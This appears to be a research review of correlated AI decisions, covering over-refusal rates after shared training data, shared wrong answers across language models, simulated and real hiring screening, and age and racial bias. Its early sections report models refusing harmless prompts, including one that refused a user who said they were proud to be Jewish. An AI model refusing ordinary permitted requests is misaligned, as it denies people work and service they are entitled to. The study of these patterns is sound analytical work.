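Shared training data is the best-supported explanation. Zhang and colleagues started with five base models that had no safety training, from three companies, and trained them on the same data. One version used Tulu-3, a public general-purpose dataset. Another added 1,300 examples of careful answers to prompts that only look harmful. A third used reasoning examples generated by another model, DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how often each version refused FalseReject prompts outright.

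| Base model | Tulu-3 | Tulu-3 and FalseReject examples | DeepSeek-R1's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 30% | 4% | 29% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 34% | 3% | 12% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 30% | 1% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 34% | 1% | 3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 43% | 1% | 3% |

Models from different companies had similar refusal rates after training on the same added examples. A single base model, Llama-3 8B, refused from 1% to 43% of the prompts, depending on its training data. The experiment shows that a dataset used by several companies could shift all their models' refusal rates in the same direction, though similar rates do not prove that the models refused the same prompts.

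*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) suggests how particular mistakes might spread this way. Safety-training datasets often contain standard refusal phrases, and training on these phrases makes models more likely to react to superficial features of a prompt than to its meaning. Companies that use the same datasets could then produce models that refuse requests because of the same harmless words.

Some of those words may describe people. Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of benign prompts that mentioned Jewish people, compared with 9% of benign prompts overall. The related Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who said they were proud to be Jewish. If an agent refused to process a cover letter for this reason, the applicant would face the same refusal at every firm using that model, and possibly at firms using other models trained on similar data.

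Training on other models' outputs could have a similar effect, but the evidence is weaker. DeepSeek-R1 refused only 0.3% of FalseReject prompts outright, and the three largest models trained on its reasoning refused 3% to 6%. These models may have learned R1's refusal behavior, or the reasoning examples may have contained hardly any refusals to learn from.

Companies' usage policies might also lead their models to refuse the same requests. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports that every model it tested refused more often on sensitive topics, including biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and mental health. This could be because the companies prohibit similar uses, but the models could also have learned from similar data that these topics are dangerous. None of these studies compared companies' written policies with their models'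 refusals.

### Why refusals might differ

Companies' choices about safety training seem to affect refusals more than a model's size does. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that a small Llama model refused political content more often than any larger model, while OLMo 7B, which is also small, was the most likely to comply. Hasan and Biswas found that refusal rates varied less within a family of models than between families. For example, over-refusal on one test rose only from 6.6% to 8.6% between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. However, they compared only a few generations, and the difference between families was not statistically significant.

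In the biology test, the company behind a model predicted refusals, but the company's home country did not. The odds of refusal were about 21 times higher for Anthropic's models than for the others, although this estimate is uncertain and the true figure could be as low as 6. Weidener and colleagues think the difference comes from the way users reach the models, not from the models themselves, because 99.8% of the Anthropic refusals had the same reason, safety policy. Anthropic's separate filters would explain that pattern.

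Firms can also change how often a model refuses through the instructions they give it. Weidener and colleagues tried several versions of the opening instructions on five models. Refusal rates for the two Anthropic models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while rates for the other three changed by 27 to 87 points. Refusal rates could therefore vary much more from firm to firm for agents built on those three models than for agents built on the Anthropic models.

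*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), which tested older models, found that refusals were more common when the prompt allowed a free-form answer than when it required a specific response. An agent that must return "approve" or "decline" may therefore refuse less often than the same model in a chat window.

Some models now give partial answers instead of refusing. In the biology test, half of the 18 leading models often helped with the riskiest prompts but added warnings. Microsoft's Phi-4 models partially answered roughly 30% to 40% of FalseReject prompts, far more than GPT models did. OpenAI's o3 tended to refuse flatly, while Claude models more often gave some explanation.

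Software can easily misread replies that open with a refusal and then answer anyway. Jordan found that a search for typical refusal phrases put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 33%, while the judges put it at 21%, because the model often replied this way. If two lenders received the same reply about the same applicant, one lender's system might process the application while the other's recorded a refusal.

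## Shared errors between models and simulated hiring markets

An agent that agrees to process an application can still misjudge it. If different models misjudge the same people, a variety of models helps applicants less than the number of models suggests. Researchers have tested for shared errors by comparing models' wrong answers in exams and their ratings of the same job applicants. The models only responded to single prompts, so the results apply more directly to screening software than to agents that gather their own information.

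### Shared data and shared foundation models

In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that if decision-makers build their systems from the same parts, such as training data or a foundation model, those systems will more often fail the same people. They tested it on prediction models and counted any wrong prediction about a person as a failure, so a failure in these experiments is not necessarily a rejection.

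The hypothesis mostly held for training data. One experiment, for example, used US census records to train three models to predict whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. The three models learned either from the same sample of people or from separate samples of the same population. Across three datasets and four types of model, sharing a sample generally increased the number of people whom every model got wrong, though there were exceptions.

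The models' error rates were nearly the same in both versions, so a test of each model's accuracy would not have revealed the difference. An audit of racial groups might have missed it too, because the excess in the census data was clear for individuals but almost absent for groups.

The results for foundation models were mixed. In one experiment, models had to predict whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Some models were trained only on these photographs. Others were built on CLIP, a foundation model for images, either by training a small classifier on top of the unchanged model or by adjusting all its parameters. The models without CLIP had the most failures in common, although the hypothesis was that they would have the fewest. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that these models picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much broader training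 protected the others.

Shared failures also depended on how developers adapted the foundation model. Models built on CLIP had more failures in common when developers left CLIP unchanged than when they adjusted it, and the same was true of RoBERTa, a language model. But keeping 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged produced no more overlap than adjusting all of them. The share of parameters that two systems have in common is therefore a poor predictor of how often they fail the same people.

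A firm that only writes instructions for a model leaves all the model's parameters unchanged, so its situation most resembles the condition with the most overlap. However, Bommasani and colleagues did not test instructions, and their models were far simpler than those behind current agents.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compares finished language models from many companies, using answers that two public leaderboards had already collected. Stanford's HELM leaderboard supplied answers from 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. The leaderboard from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, supplied answers from 349 downloadable models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

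Two good models will often agree because both answer correctly, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option. On a question with four options, two models that each picked a wrong option at random would match a third of the time.

| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, if chosen at random | Same wrong answer, observed average | Pairs of models above the random rate |
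|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 33% | 60% | 97.5% |
| Hugging Face | 12.7% | 42.3% | 100% |

Some pairs of models made almost identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and on those they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. A customer who consulted both for a second opinion would hardly ever have got a different answer. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

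More accurate models agreed more often on their errors. When two models of average accuracy from different companies were both wrong on HELM, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That rate was 2 percentage points higher if the models came from the same company, and about 14 points higher if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, a shared company added 7 points and a shared base architecture added 8, both more than the 5 points added by the same increase in accuracy.

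*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion with a different measure. It starts from the agreement one would expect from the models' accuracy alone. If two models answer correctly with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and each question has K options, the expected agreement is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(K − 1).

The first part is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong in the same way. The measure is the observed agreement minus the expected agreement, divided by 1 minus the expected agreement. It equals 0 when models agree only as much as their accuracy implies, and 1 when they always agree. Two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions should agree on about 65% of them. If they actually agree on 80%, the measure is about 0.42. (The full version also uses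 the probability that each model gives to every option.)

By this measure too, more capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues also report that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, strengthens the trend.

When models make similar mistakes, it is harder to use one to check another. Kim and colleagues graded models by treating another model's answers as correct. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the grader had made the same mistake. The inflation was often especially large for models from the grader's own company. A lender that uses a second model to review the first one's rejections could likewise mistake a shared error for confirmation.

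### Simulated employers

How well an applicant suits a job is partly a matter of opinion, unlike the answer to an exam question. For their hiring test, Kim and colleagues had 20 models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI score each of 60 real résumés against each of 30 real job descriptions on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers also scored 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand.

The models tended to differ from the human scores in the same direction. The average correlation between two models' differences was about 0.65, and it was not clearly higher for models from the same company. Some of this correlation probably comes from errors in the human scores, since if a rater was too harsh on an applicant, every model would appear too generous to that applicant. But the models' scores also had a correlation of about 0.64 with each other before any comparison with the human scores.

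These scores underlie the simulated market mentioned earlier, where 20 firms each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently. Five or six independent firms would have given applicants roughly the same chance of at least one interview.

Using a variety of models still helped a great deal. If all 20 firms had used one model, they would all have interviewed the same 25% of applicants, and the other 75% would have got no interview.

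The paper compares five ways firms might rank applicants. In a second simulation, 30 firms each hire one person from the 60 applicants, so half the applicants go without a job in every case.

| How firms rank applicants | People without an interview | How well the people hired fit the jobs | How much applicants like the jobs they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| All use one model | Most | Worst of the methods that use models | Most |
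| Each uses a random model from one company | Slightly more than with random models from any company | In between | In between |
| Each uses a recent model from one of the five companies | Slightly more than with random models from any company | Best | In between |
| Each uses a random model from any company | Fewest of the methods that use models | In between | Less |
| Each ranks applicants at random | Almost none, if there are many firms | No relation to fit | Least |

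Moving from one shared model to any mixture of models reduced exclusion the most. Drawing the mixture from several companies instead of one reduced it only a little further. This fits the leaderboard results, where models from different companies also made many of the same mistakes.

Simulated firms hired the most suitable people when they used recent models, even though those models agreed with each other more than randomly chosen ones did. Each recent model was more accurate, which outweighed the loss of variety. An employer therefore has little reason to choose an unusual model for the sake of applicants, because the employer would probably make worse hires.

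The second simulation also supports much of Peng and Garg's theory of matching markets. People who found work under a single shared model were more likely to get a job they wanted, but extra applications helped applicants less. Under the shared model, someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find work as someone who sent one, compared with about seven times as likely under random rankings.

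The 20% exclusion rate includes people whom firms had good reason to reject. The résumés came in equal numbers from three fields: general IT, web development, and consulting or finance. All the firms in each simulated market advertised the same job, so 40 of the 60 applicants came from other fields. Kim and colleagues accept that some exclusion may be reasonable when a résumé is clearly a poor fit, and note that their exclusion rate does not account for how suitable the applicants were.

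### Before and after post-training

Kim and colleagues tested finished models, so they could not tell which stage of training had made the models alike. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then post-train it with example answers and feedback so that it follows instructions and gives better responses. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten downloadable models before and after post-training, each from a different developer, including Google, Alibaba, IBM and Mistral.

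Each prompt described a vacancy and two applicants, and the model had to choose which one to interview. The researchers generated the applicants from real labour-market data on 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. They created ten pairs for each occupation, or 760 in all.

One applicant in each pair stayed the same, while the other appeared in eight versions with identical qualifications. The name suggested a black or white man or woman, and the graduation year implied an age of 22–35 or 45–58. Each model compared every version with the fixed applicant 20 times, and the varied applicant was listed first in half of these trials. The callback rate is the share of the 20 trials in which the model chose the varied applicant.

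Bone and colleagues count an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models choose them less than half the time. The base models systemically excluded 5.6% of applicants, and the post-trained models excluded 17.3%.

The paper does not give a baseline for these percentages. The two applicants in a pair are equally strong on average. If each model chose between them by an independent coin toss, about 1% of the varied applicants would lose with at least nine of the ten models. If all ten models always favoured the same applicant in each pair, about 50% would. The post-trained models therefore agreed much more than chance would predict but were far from unanimous.

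Some of the increase may have occurred because the base models lacked clear preferences. Since the order of applicants alternated, a model that always named whoever came first would choose the varied applicant exactly half the time and never count towards exclusion. Two of the base models, Granite 4 and Moonlight, showed almost no link between an applicant's qualifications and their callback rate. Once such models acquire clear preferences, more applicants can be chosen well under half the time.

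Bone and colleagues measured the models' agreement on merit separately from their shared bias. To measure agreement on merit, they averaged each applicant's callback rate over all eight versions, which removes the effect of name and age, and checked whether models favoured the same applicants. The average correlation between two models was 0.377 higher after post-training. To measure shared bias, they compared each version of an applicant with the version that described a young white man, and checked whether models reacted in the same way to the same names and ages. That correlation rose by only 0.092 after post-training.

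Bone and colleagues conclude that the main reason the models agree more is that they have become better at picking the stronger applicant. The study's measures of job titles, degrees and skills explained 9.3% of the variation in callback rates before post-training and 16.5% afterwards.

This supports their view but does not prove it. The measures record how closely the wording of an applicant's profile matches that of the vacancy, and they leave most of the variation unexplained. They also leave out the applicant's university, which the prompts named. If all ten models favoured graduates of the same universities, the results would look like agreement on merit.

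Bias had a clearer effect on which groups the models excluded. With the post-trained models, exclusion rates ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across the eight groups. The average was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. Every group had the same qualifications, so qualifications cannot explain this gap.

Post-training lowered callback rates for older applicants by 3.6 percentage points relative to younger ones, and eight of the ten models moved in that direction. Shifts on race and gender were not as consistent, and a few models accounted for most of the change. On average, the post-trained models slightly favoured black and female applicants.

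Post-training made exclusion more unequal in absolute terms but less unequal in relative terms. Under the base models, exclusion rates ranged from 2.9% for the least excluded group to 8.3% for the most excluded, a gap of 5.4 percentage points. After post-training, the gap was 9.5 points, but the most excluded group was less than twice as likely to be excluded as the least excluded group, down from almost three times as likely.

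The Allen Institute for AI publishes intermediate versions of its Olmo model, so Bone and colleagues could see when the age bias grew. The disadvantage for older applicants rose from about 5 points to 10 during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers, and later stages hardly changed it. Supervised fine-tuning also improved the model's ability to choose applicants whose skills matched the job more than any other stage did. Public datasets for this stage are common, so several developers could introduce the same bias by using the same examples, and the same might happen with over-refusals. The evidence on timing comes from only one model.

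The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers asked the question. In a second test, the models rated one applicant at a time from 1 to 10. Exclusion rates across the groups ranged from 0.4% to 0.9% for the base models and from 47% to 55% for the post-trained ones. Post-training again increased exclusion and older applicants again did worse, but the 17.3% is not an estimate for a real labour market.

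The test also excluded the largest models. Bone and colleagues needed access to the base versions, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep private for their leading models. They also chose models that could run on a single graphics processor, so the models tested had between 14 and 35 billion parameters. The leaderboard results suggest that more accurate models might agree even more, but they do not show whether those models would share the same age bias.

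Real employers would probably disagree with one another more than these models did. All ten models received the same short profiles and the same instructions, while employers write their own instructions and may have different information. The applicant also faced the same rival every time. Someone who loses to that rival ten times might do better at another firm with weaker applicants.

The models could not refuse to answer, because the software accepted only one of the two names as an answer. The experiment therefore measures only adverse decisions. Model refusals or provider blocks could exclude more people.

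### What independent models would do

All these studies compare models against an assumption about how independent models would behave. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that the apparent excess agreement can nearly disappear when that assumption changes. Two of the three worked on earlier papers about monoculture, and Garg also co-authored the study with the 20 simulated firms.

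Their first objection is that some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions in an exam are easy and half are hard, and two unconnected models each answer 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones correctly. Both are 60% accurate overall, so a baseline that uses only accuracy predicts that they will be wrong together on 16% of questions. They will be wrong together on 25%, because their errors fall mostly on the hard questions. Weak loan applicants whom any lender would probably refuse create the same effect.

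Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others. The 33% baseline for HELM assumes that a mistaken model is equally likely to pick any of the three wrong options. If one option attracted 75% of mistaken answers and the others 15% and 10%, two independent models would choose the same wrong option about 60% of the time when both were wrong, which is the average Kim and colleagues observed. They acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to being right and that some questions are harder.

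**Adding difficulty to the baseline.** In their first experiment, Jo and colleagues reanalysed both leaderboards with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the probability that a model responds correctly to an item as

Φ(aθ + d),

where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so the method could also allow for tempting wrong options.

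They then subtracted the predicted probabilities from the models' actual results and checked whether the remainders were correlated. If two models still go wrong together more often than their abilities and the items' difficulty predict, the remainders will be positively correlated.

The models appeared strongly correlated under baselines that ignored item difficulty, including those of Kim and Goel. When Jo and colleagues let difficulty vary between items, most of the correlation disappeared. It became slightly negative for some pairs of models on HELM, but some positive correlation remained on Hugging Face.

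**Changing the set of models.** The second experiment shows why the models could be more alike than the first might suggest. The method has no outside information about which questions are hard, so it estimates difficulty from how many models get each question wrong. If the models share weaknesses, the questions that expose those weaknesses will look hard.

Ten copies of one model all answer a given question correctly or all get it wrong, so the method can label every question either very easy or very hard. Those labels explain all the results, and no correlation remains. The copies then appear to be independent models that took an exam with no questions of medium difficulty.

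Jo and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. When they analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the models seemed uncorrelated, although they probably shared much of their design and training. As they added models from other companies, the correlation between OpenAI's models began to appear. The other models correctly answered some of the questions that OpenAI's models got wrong, which showed that those questions were not hard for every model.

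The researchers repeated the test with models they had trained to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Forty of these were random forests, which combine many decision trees and tend to behave alike. When tested on their own, the forests looked independent, and their correlation became visible only after the researchers added other types of model and then 25 artificial models whose successes were random.

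More data of the same kind would not solve this problem. Jo and colleagues prove that, for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some sufficiently complicated baseline makes the models look independent. The correlations on both leaderboards shrank towards zero as the researchers allowed for more kinds of ability, up to 64.

They therefore recommend that researchers decide in advance which kinds of agreement the baseline should treat as normal, and state why. Researchers should then use a varied set of models and report whether the result holds under other reasonable baselines. If it does not, they should look for the reason.

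Jo and colleagues applied this advice to the two leaderboards. On HELM, a single scale of ability described the models well, but the researchers could not tell whether this was because the models were independent or too similar to reveal any differences. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that seemed to match their developers and model families, and had little to do with overall accuracy or strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that at least part of the agreement on Hugging Face comes from the models' common origins.

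Jo and colleagues did not reanalyse the hiring simulations, but an applicant's suitability plays much the same role as a question's difficulty. The 0.3% baseline assumes that every applicant has a 25% chance of an interview at every firm. Suppose instead that a quarter of applicants are so unsuitable that they have only a 1% chance at each firm, while the rest have a 33% chance. Firms would still interview a quarter of applicants on average, but 20 firms deciding independently would leave about 20% of applicants without any interview, the same figure as in the simulation.

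The simulation therefore doesn't establish that the models made shared mistakes about 20% of applicants. Two-thirds of the applicants came from other fields, so a sizeable group was quite likely unsuitable. The models' departures from human scores were correlated, which is better evidence of shared mistakes, although errors by the human raters may inflate the correlation.

The 17.3% in the later experiment has the same weakness, because some of the applicants who lost with nearly every model were probably weaker than their rivals. The difference between age groups avoids this problem because each older applicant had a younger counterpart with the same qualifications and the same rival, so comparing them doesn't require estimating how strong the applicant was.

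A researcher might also make the opposite mistake, deciding that an applicant is unsuitable because all 20 models gave them a low score, and so removing that person from the count of excess rejections. If the models share an error, the count would then miss the people it harms. Researchers who study records from deployed hiring systems face the same difficulty when they know who was rejected but not who could have done the job.

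Evidence from outside the models would help separate the two explanations. Human raters could assess the people every model rejects, preferably with several raters per person to reduce the effect of individual quirks. Their ratings alone would not settle the question, since recruiters can share biases with each other and with models that learned from human writing. Employers could also interview a random sample of these rejected applicants and see how many do well.

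## Hiring records from a vendor used by 156 employers

The largest set of records on correlated refusals in real hiring comes from pymetrics, a company whose software screened job applicants for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Bommasani and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions. Every applicant had an anonymous ID, so the researchers could follow one person across several employers. Pymetrics supplied the data voluntarily and could not veto the findings. The adverse decisions in these records came from an older kind of screening algorithm and involved no language models or agents.

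### How pymetrics screened applicants

Employers sent their applicants to pymetrics to play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning. In one game, players pop balloons as a test of how much risk they will tolerate. The algorithm's input was only how people played, not their names or résumés.

Pymetrics trained its models separately for each client. It used the game results of at least 50 people already doing the job as examples of good candidates, and random profiles from its own database as counterexamples. The employer influenced the model mainly by choosing which employees to use. The model then scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and anyone above 0.5 received a recommendation.

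On average, 41.8% of applications fell below the cutoff. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections because each position attracted about 2,400 applications, too many to read. This is probably right in most cases, but some employers sorted applicants into finer categories, and recruiters with smaller applicant pools do sometimes shortlist people whom an algorithm ranks in the bottom half. Recommended applicants were also still far from being hired, since the employer would have had to choose from about 1,400 of them for a typical position.

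Pymetrics kept each person's game results and reused them for any other application within 330 days. An applicant who played badly once therefore brought the same results to every pymetrics client they applied to in that period.

### Who got no recommendations

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. Of those who applied to ten, 4% were recommended for none. If rejections had been independent, with 41.8% of applicants rejected for each position, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues calculate the rates expected under independence more exactly, using each position's own rejection rate, and find that more people were rejected from every position they applied to than expected, however many applications they made.

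Between four and ten applications, the share of people without a recommendation fell by about 14% with each additional application. If the outcomes had been independent, it would have fallen by more than half each time.

The 4% of applicants who applied to exactly ten positions and got no recommendation were only about 20 people out of 522, compared with about 3,600 of those who applied to four. Most applicants (84%) applied to just one position through pymetrics. The study also counts positions rather than employers, and employers had 11 positions each on average, so ten rejections could have come from fewer than ten companies. Some of the 20 may have found work through employers that did not use pymetrics.

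Employers sharing a model could explain some of the excess, but most of it must have another source, because very few applicants applied to two companies that used the same model. Forty-two models served more than one employer, which linked 142 pairs of companies. Anyone who applied to both companies in a pair got the same score from each, as long as their game results were still valid. This is true only of companies that share a model, although Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, says it happens whenever two companies use pymetrics.

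Although the models were trained separately, twelve of the games were the same for every position, and the counterexamples came from one database. Models that give similar weights to the same stored results will produce similar outputs, even if each employer chose its own employees as examples.

### Running the same people through every model

Because the models always gave the same output for the same input, the researchers could find out how applicants would have fared at other employers. They asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through every applicable model and obtained results for 939 people and 495 models. No applicant was rejected by every model, and the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of them, or 11%.

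Because no one would apply to 495 kinds of job, Bommasani and colleagues also simulated a more realistic search. For each person, they started with the models that had actually assessed that person, then added every model that had assessed some of the same applicants as those models. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. They then drew models at random from each person's larger set. The share of people without a recommendation first fell below 0.1% at 25 models, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

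Individuals vary widely around the average. If 11% of models recommend someone, there is about a one-in-three chance that ten randomly chosen models would all reject that person, and a 6% chance that 25 would.

The simulation also avoids a problem in the raw records, where people choose how often to apply. Suppose 100 people apply to one position and 42 are rejected. All 42 apply to a second position, but only half of the 58 successful applicants do. If the second position also rejects 42% of people at random, about 25% of those with two applications will be rejected twice. The independence baseline is 18%, so exclusion looks too high even though the decisions were independent. In the simulation, the researchers set the number of applications, and exclusion still fell more slowly than it would under independence.

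### Shared mistakes or real differences

None of this shows that using one vendor caused the excess. In Smith's interview with the researchers, Bana says the paper contains no causal evidence.

Differences between applicants, like those between the weaker and stronger loan applicants earlier, would be enough to produce the published figures. Suppose 15% of applicants have an 88% chance of rejection at any position, the other 85% have a 34% chance, and each decision is independent given those chances. The average rejection rate is then 42%. About 10% of people who apply to four positions are rejected from all four, and about 4% of those who apply to ten are rejected from all ten. The real spread of chances is surely smoother than this, but the observed rates alone cannot rule out this kind of explanation.

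The records also don't show whether the people rejected everywhere they applied were poor candidates or good ones who scored too low on the games. Bommasani and colleagues list this among the study's limitations.

If every sampled applicant in the simulation gets a recommendation from at least 52 models, then pymetrics' models did not rate any of them unsuitable for all work. But a recommendation for warehouse work does not show that ten banks were wrong to reject the same person as a financial analyst.

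The best remedy for repeated rejections depends on their cause. If the games misjudge someone, applying to an employer with a different vendor might help. If the person played while ill, playing again might be enough. If the person is unsuited to the jobs, neither would help much. Comparing people who applied twice on the same game results with people who played again in between would help show how much the 330-day rule contributes. Bana recommends that employers let a random subset of applicants past the first stage and see how they fare, which would provide some of the missing evidence on suitability.

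### The comparison with invented applicants

Bommasani and colleagues argue that the excess is a feature of centralised screening by comparing the pymetrics records with an earlier experiment on discrimination. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Employers responded to about 24% of the applications within 30 days.

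The experiment did not send one résumé to many employers, so the researchers studying hiring had to reconstruct its invented applicants. They treated applications that matched on name, race, gender, age group and several other traits as coming from one person. They then counted how often every employer ignored the same applicant.

| Applications | Invented applicants | No contact, if independent | No contact, observed |
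|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 375 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 218 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The observed rates are close to the baseline, and the difference is not statistically significant. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be specific to systems in which one provider evaluates everyone. They acknowledge that the datasets differ in other ways, including job level, countries covered and the share of applicants who passed.

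The bigger difficulty is that the invented applicants had almost no lasting strengths or weaknesses for employers to agree about. Kline and colleagues gave each application relevant work experience and drew its other details at random. Two applications from the same "person" could therefore have different schools and job histories, whereas a real applicant takes the same work record, good or poor, to every employer.

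The traits that did stay the same had small effects. For example, a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by about 2 percentage points. Over ten applications, that would raise the exclusion rate from about 6.39% to 6.44%, an increase too small to detect among 124 applicants.

The experiment also left out the stage that pymetrics handles. When an employer required a personality test or another assessment, Kline and colleagues filled in the answers so that the applicant would pass. These applicants would therefore have passed one vendor's test even if it would have rejected the same real people at all 108 companies.

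One would therefore expect independence in this experiment whether or not employers agree about real people. A fairer comparison would follow real applicants across employers that use unrelated screening methods.

In the experiment, the most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination, so an applicant could avoid much of the harm by applying elsewhere. Bone and colleagues point out that a shared language model could replace this variation among employers with a single pattern.

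### Systems tested against known answers

All five researchers behind the hiring study had earlier worked on *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023). That paper examined commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM that identified emotions in faces, recognised spoken commands or judged whether a text was positive. It compared three systems for each task, using eleven datasets in total. Unlike the hiring records, these datasets had known answers, so the study could identify which results were wrong. In every dataset, all three systems were wrong together more often than would be expected if their errors were independent.

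| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces (RAFDB) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Positive or negative text (SHOP) | 8%, 10%, 12% | 0.1% | 3.9% |

Users could often switch to another system when one misunderstood them, but switching would not have helped with items that all three systems got wrong. Later improvements to the systems did not help much with these items either. When a system improved between 2020 and 2022, only about 10% of its improvements were on items that both rivals also got wrong, although such items made up 27% of those it could have improved on. On one dataset, Amazon's system corrected 78 errors that all three systems had made, but it also made 78 new errors on items that both rivals already got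 wrong.

Some items were harder than others. In one set of faces, the systems were more likely to fail together on images that human annotators disagreed about, but they also failed together on some images whose emotion was obvious to nearly all the annotators. Toups and colleagues estimate that difficulty alone could explain the pattern only if about a quarter of items were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average, which they consider quite extreme. They could not test whether shared training data or components were responsible, because the companies disclosed too little about how they built the systems.

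They still prefer independence as the baseline, since difficulty depends on who or what is being tested. They add that a person whom every system fails suffers the same harm whatever the cause. That is a good reason to measure exclusion, but it doesn't show whether using more varied systems would reduce it.

Toups and colleagues compared two medical models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions, using biopsy results to establish which were malignant. Relative to the rates expected from independent errors, the dermatologists were both right or both wrong more often than the models were, so a human second opinion is not automatically independent. Only the models showed a clear racial pattern. Both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than expected from independent errors on the darkest skin, and 1.5 points less often on the lightest.

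### What carries over to AI agents

The pymetrics records are most relevant to markets where many firms buy separately adapted systems from one supplier. They show that adapting systems separately does not guarantee independent decisions, which is also a concern when firms build agents on the same foundation model.

The size of the effect probably does not carry over to AI agents. The pymetrics models predate screening by language models, and Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), written by the same researchers, notes that companies are now building hiring tools with language models and agents. An applicant can rewrite a résumé for each job, which might make agents' decisions less correlated than scores from stored game results. An agent may also give different answers to the same application, which a pymetrics model never did. But clients of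 different hiring vendors could still get correlated decisions if the vendors, like the ten banks' suppliers, had all built on one foundation model. The pymetrics data cannot show which of these influences would be larger.

### Racial disparities that averages concealed

The study's findings on race do not depend on the independence baseline. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a selection process warrants scrutiny for what lawyers call adverse impact if it selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most-selected group and the difference is statistically significant.

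Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which passes the test. Bommasani and colleagues then applied the test to each position separately, because the US guidelines define discrimination job by job. About 11% of the positions they could test had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and these positions received 26% of all applications from Black people. 5% had an adverse impact on Asian applicants, and these received 15% of all applications from Asian people.

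Pooling results across jobs can hide such differences. Suppose an algorithm recommends 62% of Black applicants and 52% of white applicants for a warehouse job, but 38% and 50% for a finance job. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the two jobs, the combined rates are 50% and 51%, and an audit of the combined rates would show almost no disparity. For the finance job, however, the Black rate is 76% of the white rate.

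Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model and never gave the models an applicant's race. Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. A friend of hers observed that risk feels different to someone at the poverty line, which could affect how a person plays the balloon game. Employers' existing workforces, which supplied the examples of good candidates, may also have lacked diversity.

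Most applicants did not report their race, and the researchers expect their figures to understate the problem. Adverse impact can justify an investigation but does not prove that an employer broke the law. The Stanford HAI article states that such tools increase racial bias, but the study lacks the comparison needed to support that claim, which is how the same employers would have chosen without the software. Pymetrics' owner, Harver, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment.

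### Mobley v. Workday

In a similar case, a job applicant named Mobley is suing the vendor Workday in a federal court in California over rejections by many employers. Workday sells hiring software to more than 11,500 organisations. Mobley alleges that its AI tools blocked him from over 100 jobs before the employers had considered him, according to Hale (2026), in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*. The legal claims concern discrimination, so the plaintiffs do not have to show that the refusals were statistically correlated.

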